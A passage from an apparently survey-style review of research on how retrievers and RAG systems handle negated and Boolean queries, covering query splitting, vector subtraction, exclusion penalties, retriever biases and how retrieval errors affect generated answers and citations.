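The plain retriever performs worse with each added negation, while performance with the split query stays about the same. Random scoring would get about 0.7 on the synthetic test, so with two or three negations the plain retriever probably does worse than chance, because it favors the topics the query rules out. Queries with three negated terms are artificial, though, since almost no document in a real collection is about any of three given topics.

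Splitting the query lowered the score on NFCorpus when nothing was negated. A simpler method has Llama reason about the question and then searches with the text of that reasoning. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, this method did slightly better than splitting on all three collections.

Faltings and colleagues also tried adding the scores for both AND and OR while keeping 1 − *x* for NOT. On the synthetic test with NV-Embed-V1, this scored 0.97, the same as their default rules. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of the wanted and excluded phrases and *p* is a passage vector, all of length 1, the score for "*a* AND NOT *b*" is then

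$$a\cdot p+(1-b\cdot p)=1+(a-b)\cdot p$$

Ranking by this score is the same as searching with the single query vector *a* − *b*. A single vector can therefore pass this test, but the encoder doesn't produce a suitable one from the full sentence. The result also shows that the test barely distinguishes "and" from "or", since this rule treats them identically.

*NSFL* reports a seemingly contradictory result on QUEST, where combining separate scores by the product rule lowered BGE-Large's mean average precision to 0.054, from the plain retriever's score of 0.065. The choice of queries could explain part of the conflict, since 28 of Faltings and colleagues' 32 query patterns contain a negation, compared with only two of the six in *NSFL*.

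Results from Krasakis and colleagues support this explanation. When they combined separate SPLADE scores on QUEST, nDCG@10 rose from 0.132 to 0.228 for exclusion but fell from 0.243 to 0.204 for disjunction. For conjunction, Recall@100 dropped from 0.209 to 0.111. A likely reason is that retrievers often misjudge even single conditions on QUEST, and multiplying two unreliable scores compounds the errors.

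### Subtracting the excluded topic

Krasakis and colleagues also combined the vectors directly. For birds of Colombia but not of Venezuela, subtracting the SPLADE vector for "birds of Venezuela" from the one for "birds of Colombia" gives "Venezuela" the intended negative weight, but it also cancels "birds", which both vectors contain. On QUEST's exclusion queries, this plain subtraction scored 0.120, slightly worse than the original query.

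They therefore subtracted only the words that do not appear in the wanted part:

$$Q=A-B^{*}$$

Here *B*\* is the excluded part's vector with the weight of every word in *A* set to zero. In the query about non-European monarchs, this gave "european" a weight of −1.17, while "monarch" kept its full weight. The nDCG@10 for exclusion rose to 0.258, nearly twice the original query's score.

Dropping the exclusion from the query had already reached 0.233, so most of the gain comes from no longer attracting passages with the excluded word, and penalizing those passages adds little. Krasakis and colleagues suspect that dropping the exclusion works better on QUEST than it would elsewhere, because the collection is fairly small and the wanted and excluded parts of a query often have little in common. When the two parts were very similar, as in "Books about French monarchs but not Napoleon", careful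 subtraction clearly outperformed dropping the exclusion.

An older method, orthogonal negation, removes the part of the wanted vector that points toward the excluded topic. The resulting vector is at right angles to the excluded one, so matching the excluded topic neither helps nor hurts a passage. The method scored 0.235, almost the same as dropping the exclusion from the query. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) makes the same point about image search, where removing the dog direction from "a photo of a cat without a dog" makes the model ignore dogs but not reject photographs that contain them.

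Vector arithmetic helped much less with conjunction. Adding the two SPLADE vectors raised nDCG@10 only from 0.063 to 0.068, because a sum cannot require both conditions. Krasakis and colleagues then added dimensions for pairs of words, such as "Colombia" together with "Venezuela", which a document matches only if its vector includes both. This raised nDCG@10 to 0.080 and Recall@100 from 0.209 to 0.268, but the extra dimensions make the index much larger.

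### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, apply a similar penalty to ordinary embedding retrievers. GPT-4o mini extracts a short "trap query" for the excluded topic, which for the tulip query would be "tulips". A document *d* then gets the score

$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

where *s* is the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *q* is the original query and β sets the strength of the penalty. Over a whole collection, this too is equivalent to searching with one modified query vector.

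The table shows how often the wanted and the excluded document appeared in the top five with text-embedding-3-large. The last row uses a rewritten query without the exclusion.

| Penalty β | Wanted, ExcluIR | Excluded, ExcluIR | Wanted, BoolQuestions | Excluded, BoolQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 25.9% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
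| 0.7 | 91.6% | 7.9% | 93.2% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 83.1% | 3.5% | 69.0% | 9.6% |
| Exclusion dropped, no penalty | 93.3% | 34.6% | 97.2% | 90.7% |

On ExcluIR, a penalty of 0.7 removes most of the excluded documents from the top five and loses few of the wanted ones. As in the QUEST experiment, much of the improvement comes from dropping the exclusion from the query. But the penalty has a larger effect here, because it can reduce violations well below the 34.6% that remain after that step.

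On BoolQuestions, the same penalty leaves three quarters of the excluded passages in the results, and stronger penalties remove many wanted ones. The wanted and excluded passages there share a broad topic, such as causes of abdominal pain, so a query without the excluded detail still retrieves both. Kim and colleagues also searched only 646 passages, so both kinds can easily rank in the top five. A value of β that works well on ExcluIR may therefore do little elsewhere, and a developer would have to choose one for each collection.

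Kim and colleagues inspected cases where the penalty hurt the correct answer. Some correct documents mentioned the excluded entity in passing, such as a film page that listed an excluded actor. Others were very similar to the excluded document, such as two adaptations of the same work. A penalty on the whole document cannot distinguish a brief mention from the main subject. In the tulip example, a passage about Dutch daffodils could drop in the ranking because it compares daffodils with tulips.

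### Moving the query vector step by step

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, adjust the query vector by optimization. GPT-4.1-nano writes several sub-queries for what the user wants and several for what the user excludes. If *o* is the original query vector, *p*<sub>i</sub> are the *K* wanted vectors and *n*<sub>j</sub> the *M* excluded ones, DEO searches for a vector *u* that lowers

$$L(u)=\frac{\lambda_p}{K}\sum_{i}\|u-p_i\|^2-\frac{\lambda_n}{M}\sum_{j}\|u-n_j\|^2+\lambda_o\|u-o\|^2$$

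The first term pulls *u* toward the wanted vectors, the second pushes it away from the excluded ones, and the third keeps it near the original query. For text, Lee and colleagues set λ<sub>p</sub> and λ<sub>n</sub> to 1 and λ<sub>o</sub> to 0.2. Setting the gradient to zero then gives the exact solution

$$u=o+5\,(\bar{p}-\bar{n})$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{n}$ are the averages of the wanted and excluded vectors. DEO is therefore another form of vector subtraction. It stops after 20 steps, probably well before reaching this solution, and its results got worse when it ran for more than 100 steps. Stopping early limits how far the query moves from its original meaning.

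Lee and colleagues tested DEO on NegConstraint, a benchmark from *Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025) with 366 queries such as "Introduce Allen Ginsberg's works, but do not mention 'Howl'". Each query has one correct document and either one or three that violate it. The collection also contains 3,000 documents irrelevant to every query. DEO raised BGE-Large's mean average precision from 0.630 to 0.733. These scores are slightly below and slightly above the roughly 0.68 that a retriever would get by ranking each query's correct and violating documents first, in random order. On NevIR, DEO raised the share of pairs ranked correctly only from 25.5% to 27.8%.

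Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the optimization rather than to splitting the query. With the encoder BGE-M3, the full method raised mean average precision from 0.637 to 0.738, while two versions without optimization reached 0.645 and 0.664. But both versions treated the excluded sub-queries as wanted, either by averaging them into the query vector or by merging their search results with those of the other sub-queries. A fairer control would search with the wanted sub-queries alone, which is close to the shortcut that worked well in Krasakis and colleagues' experiments and on ExcluIR.

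### Measuring what a mention adds

*NSFL* avoids one weakness of separate scores by also using a text that mentions both topics. Let *S*<sub>A</sub> be a passage's similarity to the wanted topic alone and *S*<sub>AB</sub> its similarity to the combined text. For exclusion, the main rule is

$$S=S_A-g\,(S_{AB}-S_A)$$

The factor *g* is the passage's similarity to the excluded topic, divided by the highest such similarity among the candidates. The difference in parentheses measures how much mentioning the excluded topic helps the passage.

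Suppose the Dutch tulip passage scores 0.82 for "flowers that grow in the Netherlands" and 0.90 for the same text with tulips added. If *g* is 1, its score falls to 0.74. The accounting passage might score 0.30 for the first text and 0.29 for the second, so its final score stays near 0.30, without the large boost that the rule 1 − *x* gave it for being unlike tulips.

For conjunction, *NSFL* uses 2*S*<sub>AB</sub> − max(*S*<sub>A</sub>, *S*<sub>B</sub>), which lowers the score of a passage that matches one condition much better than the full query. For disjunction, it takes the highest of the passage's scores for *A*, *B*, the combined text and the original query. Both rules have exceptions for passages whose combined score is unusually high or low.

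The method re-ranks the plain retriever's top 1,000 results. The table gives mean average precision on QUEST for BGE-Large and for an encoder already trained with LogiCoL.

| Query pattern | BGE-Large | With NSFL | LogiCoL encoder | With NSFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.135 |
| A and B but not C | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| A and B | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
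| A and B and C | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| A or B | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.215 | 0.249 |

With the encoder LogiCoL had trained for logic, exclusion still improved, so the vectors still held some usable information, but conjunction hardly changed. *NSFL* attributes the worst losses on conjunctions to candidates with nearly equal scores, where a tiny correction can push a correct page down several places.

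A faster version of *NSFL* works out where an ideal result would lie among the vectors and searches from that point. It needs one search and no re-ranking, but with BGE-Large it achieved only about a third of the full method's average gain. Without the factor *g*, the exclusion rule could run as a single query vector, 2*a* − *c*, where *a* is the vector of the wanted topic and *c* is the vector of the combined text. The rules for "and" and "or" take a maximum, which a dot product with one fixed vector cannot reproduce.

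### Checking candidates against a formula

*Logical Consistency is Vital* also proposes a re-ranking method, NS-IR, that translates documents as well as queries into logic. BGE-Large retrieves 100 candidates, and GPT-4o translates the query and each candidate into first-order logic, a formal notation with symbols for "and", "not" and "for all". A request for RAG methods that do not involve prompt engineering becomes

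$$\text{RAGMethod}(x)\land\neg\text{InvolvesPromptEngineering}(x)$$

NS-IR then encodes the formulas with BGE, as if they were ordinary text, and uses the results to adjust the query and document vectors. It does not test whether a document satisfies the query's formula. One adjustment matches words in the text to their counterparts in the formula. The other mixes in the vectors of the logical symbols, with a minus sign for "not". The final score is the sum of the similarities after each adjustment.

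On NegConstraint, NS-IR raised BGE-Large's mean average precision from 0.363 to 0.533. But InteR, which uses a language model to rewrite the query without formulas, reached 0.523. NS-IR also improved results on search tasks that do not focus on negation. Much of its benefit may therefore come from the text GPT-4o adds rather than from the logic.

The translations also contain errors. The instructions to GPT-4o swap the names of the symbols for "for all" and "there exists". In a published example, a question about what counts as a business expense on a business trip became the claim that every business trip is a business expense.

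These scores are not comparable with DEO's. Plain BGE-Large scored 0.630 in Lee and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, higher than NS-IR's best result. Even a retriever that placed every violating document directly above the correct one would score about 0.43, so negation alone cannot explain the 0.363. The two teams must have set up the test differently.

OrLog, one of the re-rankers that Degenhart and colleagues tested, checks each condition separately for each candidate. For the tulip query, it judges whether the passage is about flowers that grow in the Netherlands and whether it is about tulips. When the candidates included every correct document, OrLog came close to GPT-OSS-120B, which judged the whole query at once, but did not beat it. Splitting the query may therefore matter less when a strong language model reads the query and the passage together.

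### Parsing errors, delay and missing candidates

All these methods need a correct split of the query. GPT-4.1-mini rated 91.76% of DEO's splits of NegConstraint queries as correct, but the split in the example Lee and colleagues use to explain their method is faulty. The query asks about the city of Bayreuth as a cultural center and about photomontage, excluding examples of photomontage. All three sub-queries for wanted content are about Bayreuth, and none covers photomontage. The excluded sub-queries include biographical details of photomontage artists, which the user never ruled out.

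Krasakis and colleagues avoided parsing by using the conditions and operators that QUEST provides. Their preliminary tests suggested that language models split these queries very accurately, but QUEST builds its queries from a few templates. Real requests may be less regular and harder to split, so the gains on QUEST show how well the combination rules work when the split is nearly perfect.

The arithmetic is fast. DEO's 20 steps took 0.016 seconds on an ordinary processor, and *NSFL* can rescore 1,000 candidates in microseconds. Those timings leave out the language model that splits the query, which causes most of the delay. An agent that already writes its own searches could produce the split in the same step. NS-IR needs much more computation because it translates 100 documents for each query, although a system could store the translations and reuse them.

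Re-ranking methods also depend on what the first search finds. *NSFL* takes its candidates from a search with the full query, which the encoder handles badly. With BGE-Large, re-ranking the top 100 candidates gave 98% of the performance of re-ranking 1,000, so the larger pool barely helped. Methods that change the query vector, such as DEO and Krasakis and colleagues' subtraction, search the whole collection and can find documents that the original query missed. For exclusion, a system could also fetch candidates using only the wanted part of the query, then use a language model to reject those that violate the exclusion.

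### Rewriting that hides a preference

Many RAG systems already have a language model rewrite every query, without splitting it into conditions. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rewriting removes four known biases of retrievers, which tend to favor short passages, exact word matches, answers near the beginning and repeated names. For each bias, it used 200 pairs of passages in which both contained the answer but differed in the relevant feature.

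They measured the strength of a bias by the *t*-statistic of the score differences within the pairs:

$$t=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *N* is the number of pairs. Across six retrievers, simple rewriting lowered the average size of *t* from 8.72 to 4.02, a drop of 54%. Out of 24 combinations of retriever and bias, the number with a statistically significant bias fell from 21 to 13.

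The value of *t* can fall even when the retriever's preference is just as strong. If the average difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.08, *t* is about 8.8 for 200 pairs. Doubling the standard deviation halves *t*, though the retriever still favors the same passages by the same average amount. Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewriting lowered *t* mainly by making the scores more variable, and it failed when passages combined several biases. Searching with a hypothetical answer passage written by the language model lowered *t* by only 20% to 30%, but it weakened the link between the scores and the features behind the biases.

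None of the four biases concerns logic, but the preference for exact word matches is relevant to exclusion because the query names the topic the user wants to avoid. Rewriting and the other methods lowered *t* for this bias by 39% on average. A test of query splitting could mislead in the same way if it reported only whether a preference for violating passages was still statistically significant. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many violating passages reach the top results.

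## What happens to the generated answer and its citations

The user of a RAG system sees an answer instead of a ranked list. The language model that writes the answer may ignore passages that don't meet the query's conditions, so a bad ranking does not always produce a bad answer.

A retrieval failure can harm the generated answer in one of three ways. The prompt may lack the passage with the needed evidence. It may include passages that violate the query's conditions and mislead the model. If the question has many correct answers, the prompt may contain only some of them, so the model writes an incomplete list.

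In Kim and colleagues' test on ExcluIR, the top five results usually included both the wanted and the excluded document, so the main danger is probably that the excluded one misleads the model. On QUEST, even the top 100 results from the best retrievers contained fewer than half of the correct entities, so most generated lists would probably be incomplete.

None of the studies discussed here follows queries with "and", "or" or "not" from the search to the final answer. Their evidence on answers comes from simple factual questions, multi-step questions and requests for reports, so applying it to logical queries is partly guesswork.

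### Ten passages, seven of them about tulips

Suppose a collection has passages on five flowers other than tulips that grow in the Netherlands: daffodils, hyacinths, crocuses, lilies and dahlias. For the tulip query, the retriever returns ten passages. Seven are about Dutch tulips, two about daffodils and one about hyacinths.

The generated answer might include tulips, since most of the retrieved passages are about them. A model that checks each passage against the question sets aside the seven about tulips and answers "daffodils and hyacinths". Both flowers are correct, and the model can cite a passage for each.

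The tulip passages may still be useful. If one mentions that growers plant crocuses in the same fields, crocuses belong in the answer. A filter that deleted every tulip passage before generation would have lost that information.

Lilies and dahlias are a different matter, because nothing in the prompt mentions them. Let *G* be the set of correct answers, *P* the answers that the retrieved passages support and *A* the answers the model gives. If the model uses only the passages, everything in *A* is also in *P*, so

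$$\frac{|A\cap G|}{|G|}\le\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|}$$

The right-hand side is 2/5 here, or 3/5 with the remark about crocuses. The prompt doesn't show how many flowers are missing. The model could correctly add lilies from memory, but the reader would have no source to check, and on a less familiar subject the model's memory might be wrong.

| Problem in the prompt | What a careful model can do |
|---|---|
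| Seven passages on the excluded topic | Leave tulips out of the answer |
| A correct answer inside a violating passage | Use that part of the passage |
| No passage on any other flower | Say that it found no answer, or search again |
| Only two of the five correct flowers | Warn that the list may be incomplete, or search again |
| A false statement about dahlias, with nothing to contradict it | Little, unless it knows better from memory |

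If the agent searches again with the same retriever and another query containing "other than tulips", it will probably get many of the same passages back. A search for "flowers grown in the Netherlands" or for particular flowers is more likely to find passages about flowers besides tulips.

### Documents that match the question but lack the answer

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied why a retriever picks the wrong passage and how that passage then affects a language model. They started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with individual facts marked by annotators, such as who published a video game. Templates turn these facts into questions like "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" Because the researchers knew which sentence contained each answer, they could build pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compare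 the retriever's scores for the same question.

They used 250 questions for each of these comparisons:

| Feature | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the sentence that gives the answer | Opens with another sentence about the same subject |
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end |
| Wording | Uses the same form of the name as the question | Uses another form of the name |
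| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Answer sentence and two more that name the subject | Answer sentence and two that do not |

The retrievers generally scored the first document higher in every row. This helps the user only in the first row, because in the others both documents contain the answer. One model, a version of Contriever without supervised training, even tended to prefer the document that lacked the answer. For the other models, the presence of the answer often affected the score less consistently than the features that should not matter.

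The preference for literal matches is the most relevant to exclusion. In one example, the question asks when "Seyhun" was born, and two documents refer to the same Iranian architect as "Seyhun" and "Houshang Seyhoun". When the question used the short form of a name, the *t*-statistic in favor of the document with the same form was 14.4 for a Contriever model trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for the retriever Dragon+. Dividing these by the square root of 250 gives average preferences of 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the exact match would score higher in about 82% and 85% of pairs. The preference also appeared when the question and the favored document both used the long form, so a preference for shorter documents cannot explain it.

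An exclusion query names the unwanted topic, so the same preference for shared wording would favor passages that violate the exclusion. But the experiment does not test Boolean queries, since each of its questions sets one condition and excludes nothing.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these features. One document named the subject twice and added a sentence about it that did not give the answer. The other contained the answer in one sentence, with the same four sentences from an unrelated article before and after it. Six embedding retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. The late-interaction model ColBERT did so in 7.6%, and the larger embedding retriever ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%.

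These figures are so low partly because the test documents work against the retriever. In the video game example, the answer and the text around it make up nine sentences, eight of which are about a town in Nigeria. A vector for the whole document will mostly represent the town, which is the dilution problem again. Few real pages look like this. The result shows how badly a retriever can fail when all its biases favor the wrong document, but not how often that happens.

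### What the wrong document does to the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues next gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o one document at a time and asked them the questions. With the document that contained the answer, which the retrievers had almost always rejected, the two models got 88.0% and 93.6% right, so the eight irrelevant sentences did little harm.

When given the document that named the subject but lacked the answer, the model was slightly less accurate than with no document. The difference came from cases where it replied that the document did not have the information, although it might have known the answer from memory.

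A document that stated a wrong answer did much more damage, lowering accuracy by 34% compared with giving the model no document. The retrievers ranked such documents above the correct ones in 98.8% to 100% of pairs, so a system that retrieved only one document would rarely have given the language model the correct one.

The instructions probably made this worse. They told the model to answer from the given document and output only the answer, so a model that repeated the false statement was following them. The model also had no second document to compare. A prompt with ten passages might include one that contradicts the false statement, and a careful model could report the conflict, but the experiment doesn't test this.

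Most passages that violate a query's constraints are more like documents that lack the answer than documents that state a wrong one. A passage about Dutch tulips, retrieved for a query that excludes them, is accurate but doesn't answer the question. The main harm is that it takes the place of a better passage. Negation within passages is riskier. If a user asks which treatment does not cause drowsiness, and the only passage retrieved is an outdated one that states the opposite of the current finding, nothing in the prompt allows the model to detect the error.

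### Knowing when the evidence is missing

When the prompt contains no answer, a RAG system should say so. An embedding retriever makes this harder because it always returns the *k* nearest passages, however far away they are. A search that enforces the query's conditions can return nothing, which is easier to interpret.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind, called LogicalRAG. A language-model agent writes keyword queries with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. A standard word index finds the passages that satisfy the query, and BM25 ranks them. The agent reads the results and can search again, up to eight times. In the comparison system, the same agent follows the same procedure but writes its queries in ordinary language, and a hybrid of BM25 and embeddings runs them.

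Zeng and colleagues took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the passages that supported the answers. The table shows the share of questions that each system declined to answer and the share for which it gave a wrong answer that the remaining passages did not support.

| Dataset | Refused, hybrid | Refused, LogicalRAG | Unsupported answer, hybrid | Unsupported answer, LogicalRAG |
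|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.913 | 0.943 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| HotpotQA | 0.660 | 0.733 | 0.160 | 0.110 |
| MuSiQue | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.175 | 0.110 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.828 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Over the 1,200 questions, LogicalRAG gave about 54 fewer unsupported answers, a difference too large to be chance. In the remaining cases, the systems answered correctly, perhaps from memory, even though the supporting passages were missing. The share of these cases fell slightly, from 10.5% to 9.0%, so the extra caution prevented few correct answers.

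When the evidence was available, the two systems were about equally accurate on a collection the size of Wikipedia (0.717 for LogicalRAG and 0.716 for the hybrid). On smaller collections, LogicalRAG was a little less accurate than the hybrid (0.784 against 0.807). LogicalRAG also needs a capable agent. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, it trailed the hybrid by about three percentage points even on the large collection.

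Zeng and colleagues attribute the better refusals to precise searches, because when several of them find nothing, the evidence is probably absent. This is plausible, but the logical operators may have contributed little. Disabling AND, OR and NOT lowered LogicalRAG's accuracy only from 0.736 to 0.712 on a subset of the questions. That test did not measure refusals, but plain keyword search might have improved them just as much.

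The questions take several steps, such as finding a book's author and then the author's university, and are not Boolean either. The agent uses operators to narrow its own searches, and none of the questions includes an exclusion.

For the tulip query, the agent could search for passages that contain "flowers" and "Netherlands" but not "tulips". This would exclude all seven tulip passages, but also any daffodil passage that mentions tulips once, and any passage that says "Holland" instead of "the Netherlands" unless the agent included "Holland" as an alternative.

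### How far instructions can help

Developers can also tell the language model to use only the retrieved passages. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with a looser one that let the model draw on its memory, and with giving the model no passages. They split medical questions and HotpotQA questions into small parts and had three older models, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer each part in all three ways.

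They conclude that models override good evidence much more often than retrieval fails. On the medical questions, they classed 28.4% of parts as overridden evidence and 7.0% as failed retrieval. On HotpotQA, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%. If this is right, a better retriever would not fix most of these errors.

The categories don't separate the two causes well enough to show this. All three models received passages from the same retriever, yet on the medical questions the share classed as failed retrieval was 0.1% for Llama and 20.6% for Gemini. A measure of retrieval alone would have been the same for both. Elchafei and colleagues also count evidence as overridden when a model fails with the passages alone but succeeds once it can use its memory. The same thing would happen if the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, so some of the "overridden" evidence may be passages like the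 ones about tulips.

Their answer scores are more useful because they show how the strict instruction can make answers worse. On medical questions that ask for a fact, Gemini's answers had an average F1 overlap with the reference answers of 0.222 when it could use only the passages, 0.337 when it had no passages, and 0.376 when it could add what it knew to the passages. The strict instruction keeps out statements that the passages don't support, including correct ones. For the tulip query, it would keep lilies and dahlias out of the answer unless the retriever had found them.

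### Negated questions without retrieval

A model can leave tulips out of its answer only if it understands that the question excludes them. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether negation makes questions harder for a language model without retrieval. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, and called a question risky if at least four of the six answers were wrong. They also had the model label 17 features of each question's wording, including negation, which about 4% of the questions contained.

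After accounting for the other features, Watson and colleagues found that negation multiplied the odds of a worse outcome by 1.36. About 31% of all questions were risky, and this ratio would raise an average question's chance of being risky to roughly 38%. Vague questions had a much higher odds ratio, 2.38. The simple rank correlation between negation and risk was only 0.028, partly because so few questions contain a negation. Watson and colleagues describe the link as minimal in their introduction and strong in their findings, but "modest" fits the numbers better.

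Negation may not be the cause. Negated questions differed so much from the others that Watson and colleagues did not estimate the effect of adding a negation to an otherwise similar question. Their definition of a negated question is also broad. It includes questions that exclude some results, such as "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?", and questions that don't, such as "Why didn't the test run?" But their list of negation words omits phrases such as "other than" and "besides".

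GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones probably have less trouble. The re-ranking tests on QUEST and NevIR are also more direct evidence, because they required language models to compare a condition with a passage, and the models did this much better than embedding retrievers. For a short query like the tulip one, misunderstanding the question is probably the smallest danger.

### Whether better retrieval means a better answer

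If the passages in the prompt limit what an answer can cover, retrieval scores might predict the answer's quality. Benchmarks such as CoverageBench-Negate are easy to read this way because they count the nuggets covered by the top results. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) cites some support for this from earlier work on eRAG, a method that rates each document by its effect on the generated answer. Those ratings tracked the quality of RAG answers more closely than ordinary relevance labels did.

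Their own results are less encouraging. They used 11 systems from TREC RAG 2025, a shared task in which research teams search the same collection for the same topics. For 18 topics, the language model Gemma 3 wrote an answer from each system's passages. They scored each answer by the share of the topic's most important nuggets that it fully supported. They measured retrieval by nDCG@30, first with ordinary relevance labels and then counting only relevant passages with evidence that helps answer the question.

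The stricter labels brought the ranking of retrievers somewhat closer to the ranking of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.35 when one model graded the answers and to 0.42 when another did, though with 18 topics the increase could be due to chance. Ghosh and colleagues then used 60 linear models to predict answer quality on each topic from the relationship found on the other 17, and all of them did worse than guessing the average.

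This is a reason for caution about retrieval scores, but it does not refute the claim about coverage. A passage that repeats a fact already found raises nDCG as much as one that adds a new fact at the same rank. Seven highly relevant passages about daffodils would score well on the tulip query but support a list of only one flower. Recall over distinct answers is closer to what a list question needs, but the study did not test it as a predictor. The 11 systems may also have been too similar for differences in retrieval to have a visible effect.

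The instructions to the language model also affected the outcome. Retrieving more correct items is of little use if the model names only a few of them. Ghosh and colleagues compared answers from a retriever selected using the stricter labels with answers from the one they would have selected using ordinary labels. Under a standard prompt, the choice of retriever made no difference. Under a prompt that asked for broad coverage of the facts in the passages, the retriever selected using the stricter labels raised the answer score by 0.058 with one grader and 0.032 with the other.

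In their last experiment, they replaced passages that lacked enough evidence for an answer with lower-ranked passages that had it, which is close to what a filter for violating passages would do. They compared the effect with that of removing similar passages at random. The answers improved by 0.029 when Qwen3-30B graded them, but did not improve when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. The two graders agreed on the direction of the change for only 8 of the 18 topics.

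The filter may have changed the set of passages too little to produce a clear result. Human annotators found useful evidence in 14 of 15 passages that the filter kept and the random control removed. But they also found it in 11 or 12 of the 15 that the filter removed and the control kept, so the filter mostly swapped useful passages for other useful ones. Replacing seven passages on tulips with seven on other flowers would be a far larger change.

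The disagreement between graders is a problem for any study of logical queries that evaluates the generated answer. Graders that compare embeddings would be even worse, since Frias found that many reversed statements passed their similarity thresholds. For list questions, a program can instead check the answer against the known set of correct entities.

### Citations on the right topic that state the opposite

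RAG systems often cite their sources so that readers can check the answer. An answer is traceable if readers can follow its statements back to passages that support them. A citation can look right even when the passage doesn't support the statement. For example, an answer might include the sentence "Tulips grow well in heavy clay" and cite a passage that reads "Tulips do not grow well in heavy clay." Both sentences are about tulips and clay, and they use almost the same words.

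Such a mismatch can arise in two ways. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a source for each sentence. If they choose the source by embedding similarity, a passage that denies the statement can score as high as one that confirms it. Other systems have the language model add citations as it writes. The model may then state a claim it learned in training and attach whichever passage seems to fit.

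*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes work on both kinds of system for BioGen, a biomedical task at TREC 2025. In one part of the task, a system receives a sentence from an answer and must find up to three research abstracts that support it and up to three that contradict it. The team developed its method on SciFact, a small collection of scientific claims and abstracts, with 124 claims that have supporting evidence and 64 that have contradicting evidence. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank.

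| Search method | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, 25 negated versions of the query, scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues' results suggest that the filter caused the failure. It keeps only sentences with an explicit negation, such as "no evidence of", and a second model then decides whether each of these contradicts the claim. Sahoo and colleagues blame embeddings, in which they found negated and affirmative statements indistinguishable, and recommend BM25. But with the filter, embeddings did slightly better on contradictions than BM25. The gap of 0.016 is about what a single claim out of 64 can cause, so the two methods are effectively tied. Without the filter, adding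 embeddings to BM25 helped. The very low score of 0.023 probably comes from the scoring formula, as Sahoo and colleagues also suggest. BM25 does have a practical advantage, since an ordinary word index takes much less computing to build for the 30 million abstracts in the full collection.

The filter also misses some contradictions. If the answer states that a drug does not lower blood pressure, a contradicting abstract may simply report that it did. The filter discards that sentence because it contains no negation.

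Finding contradictions was much harder in the full collection than on SciFact. By the human assessors' strict standard, 38.3% of the supporting abstracts from Sahoo and colleagues' system were correct, but only 5.0% of the contradicting ones. The best of the eight systems they checked reached 8.3% on contradictions, and three found none. Some of the sentences may have had few contradicting studies.

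In the other part of BioGen, systems wrote whole answers with citations, and an automatic judge compared each citation with its sentence. Averaged over 50 submissions, 82.7% of citations supported the sentence, 1.6% contradicted it, and about 16% did neither. Contradictions therefore seem to be rare in ordinary biomedical answers, and citations that only share the sentence's topic seem to be much more common. Contradictions could be more frequent in a collection with many reversed findings, or when questions depend on a negation.

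In Sahoo and colleagues' own system, no citation contradicted the sentence it was attached to. This is limited evidence, because the system did not include their search for contradictions and gave the language model only passages retrieved as support. A reader would therefore not learn of a study that disagreed. Good citations also did not guarantee a good answer. Human assessors accepted 24 of the system's 30 answers, the lowest number among the 17 submissions they rated.

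### Showing readers both sides

A more useful display would mark contradicting evidence as well as supporting evidence. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that reads an answer together with all its source passages and labels whether each source sentence supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each sentence in the answer.

On Chu and colleagues' test set, the model reached an F1 of 89.2 for contradictions and 75.6 for support. A version that read only one pair of sentences at a time reached 70.0 and 72.3. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since supporting and contradicting sentences often look alike and are easier to tell apart when seen together.

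But only 94 of the 3,340 contradictions in the full dataset occurred naturally. Annotators wrote the rest and placed them in separate documents, so the model may partly have learned to recognize added documents. When Chu and colleagues shuffled the source sentences, which breaks up those documents, the F1 for contradictions fell to 70.4, no better than that of the simpler version. They interpret this as proof that the model uses the relations between sentences, but the drop would also fit a model that recognizes added documents. The results on natural contradictions are more reassuring, since the full model identified 18 of the 24 in the test set and the simpler version identified one.

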